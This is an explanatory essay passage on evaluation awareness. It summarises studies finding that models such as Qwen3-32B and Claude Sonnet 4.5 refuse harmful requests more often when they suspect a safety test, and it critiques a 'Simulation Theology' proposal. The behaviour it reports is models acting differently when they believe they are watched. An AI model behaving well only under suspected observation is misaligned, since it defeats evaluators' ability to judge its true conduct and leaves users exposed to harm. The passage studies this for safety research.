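*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) contains one of the clearest measurements. The researchers studied Qwen3-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. From a set of harmful requests, they chose the 55 that most often led the model to mention being tested, and ran each one 500 times. Another model sorted the results by what Qwen had written about tests. The researchers checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with its sorting.

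| What Qwen wrote in its reasoning | Number of runs | Refused the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| The user is testing both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| Someone is testing it, but it doesn't specify what for | 1,103 | 77.2% |

Part of the 45-point gap between the first and third rows exists because different requests produced different suspicions. When every request counts equally, the average refusal rates are 38.8% and 73.6%, a gap of about 35 points.

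These figures are correlations, so the suspicion may not cause the refusals. A request that seems especially dangerous could make the model both suspect a test and refuse. To check, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted a sentence about a test into Qwen's reasoning in runs where it had not mentioned one, then let it continue. They tried 11 sentences on 52 requests, with 50 continuations each. Sentences about ability tests and safety tests had opposite effects, with a difference of 21.9 percentage points in the main comparison. But the paper is inconsistent about which kind made the model refuse more often, so we can't tell from this experiment whether suspecting a safety test causes refusals.

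They also cut off Qwen's reasoning just before it first mentioned a test and let the model continue from there. In 66% of these continuations, it wrote about the same kind of test again. The request and the earlier reasoning had apparently already led the model towards suspecting a test, and may also have led it towards refusing.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes some causal evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Researchers weakened patterns of activity inside the model that had become stronger during alignment training. When they weakened one pattern associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. However, the same pattern may also help the model recognise harmful situations,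 in which case weakening it would affect that ability too.

Models mention being tested more often than they used to. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. In a forum post, Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models more often say they suspect a test, and that this suspicion makes them seem safer than they are. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for awareness of being tested and found that several Chinese models change their behaviour when they detect a safety test. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which model is most suspicious.

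Counting what models write may also miss some cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it covers distinguish internally between tests and ordinary use, and treats this separately from whether they mention it. Qwen may therefore have suspected a test even in runs where it wrote nothing about one. Researchers still disagree about how much suspecting a test changes what models do.

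### From a suspected test to a distant observer

None of these results shows that a model believes in another civilisation or would obey one. Developers do test models, so a model can reasonably suspect a test, and it has a good idea of what the testers want. Its training has already rewarded it for refusing dangerous requests, so it can associate signs of a test with refusing without having any view about whether another civilisation is simulating or observing it.

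The Qwen results also give a reason to doubt that believing in an observer is enough to prevent harm. The model refused far less often when it wrote only that someone was testing its abilities than when it wrote that someone was testing its safety. If the difference reflects what the model thinks its observer is looking for, an AI that believes in simulators could do harm to impress them. This supports the commenter who said that an AI needs to know what its simulators want. It is also why Habdank needs the purpose and the stake as well as the observer.

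Good behaviour under observation also reveals little about a model's values. Suppose a model is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The first refuses harmful requests 90% of the time whether or not it thinks it is being watched. The second refuses 90% of the time when it thinks it is being watched and 30% of the time otherwise. If the model refuses three harmful requests in tests that it recognises, the chance that it is the first kind is still 50%. If it refuses three when it doesn't suspect a test, the chance rises to 96%.

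If Simulation Theology worked, researchers could no longer make this comparison, because the AI would always believe that someone was watching. Both kinds of model would refuse 90% of the time in every scenario, so both would pass Habdank's test of whether behaviour stays the same when nobody seems to be looking. To tell them apart, researchers would have to weaken the belief and see how the AI behaved. The arguments and fake messages he proposes might do this with today's models, but trying it with an AI too powerful for anyone to supervise, the kind he designed the worldview for, could be very dangerous.
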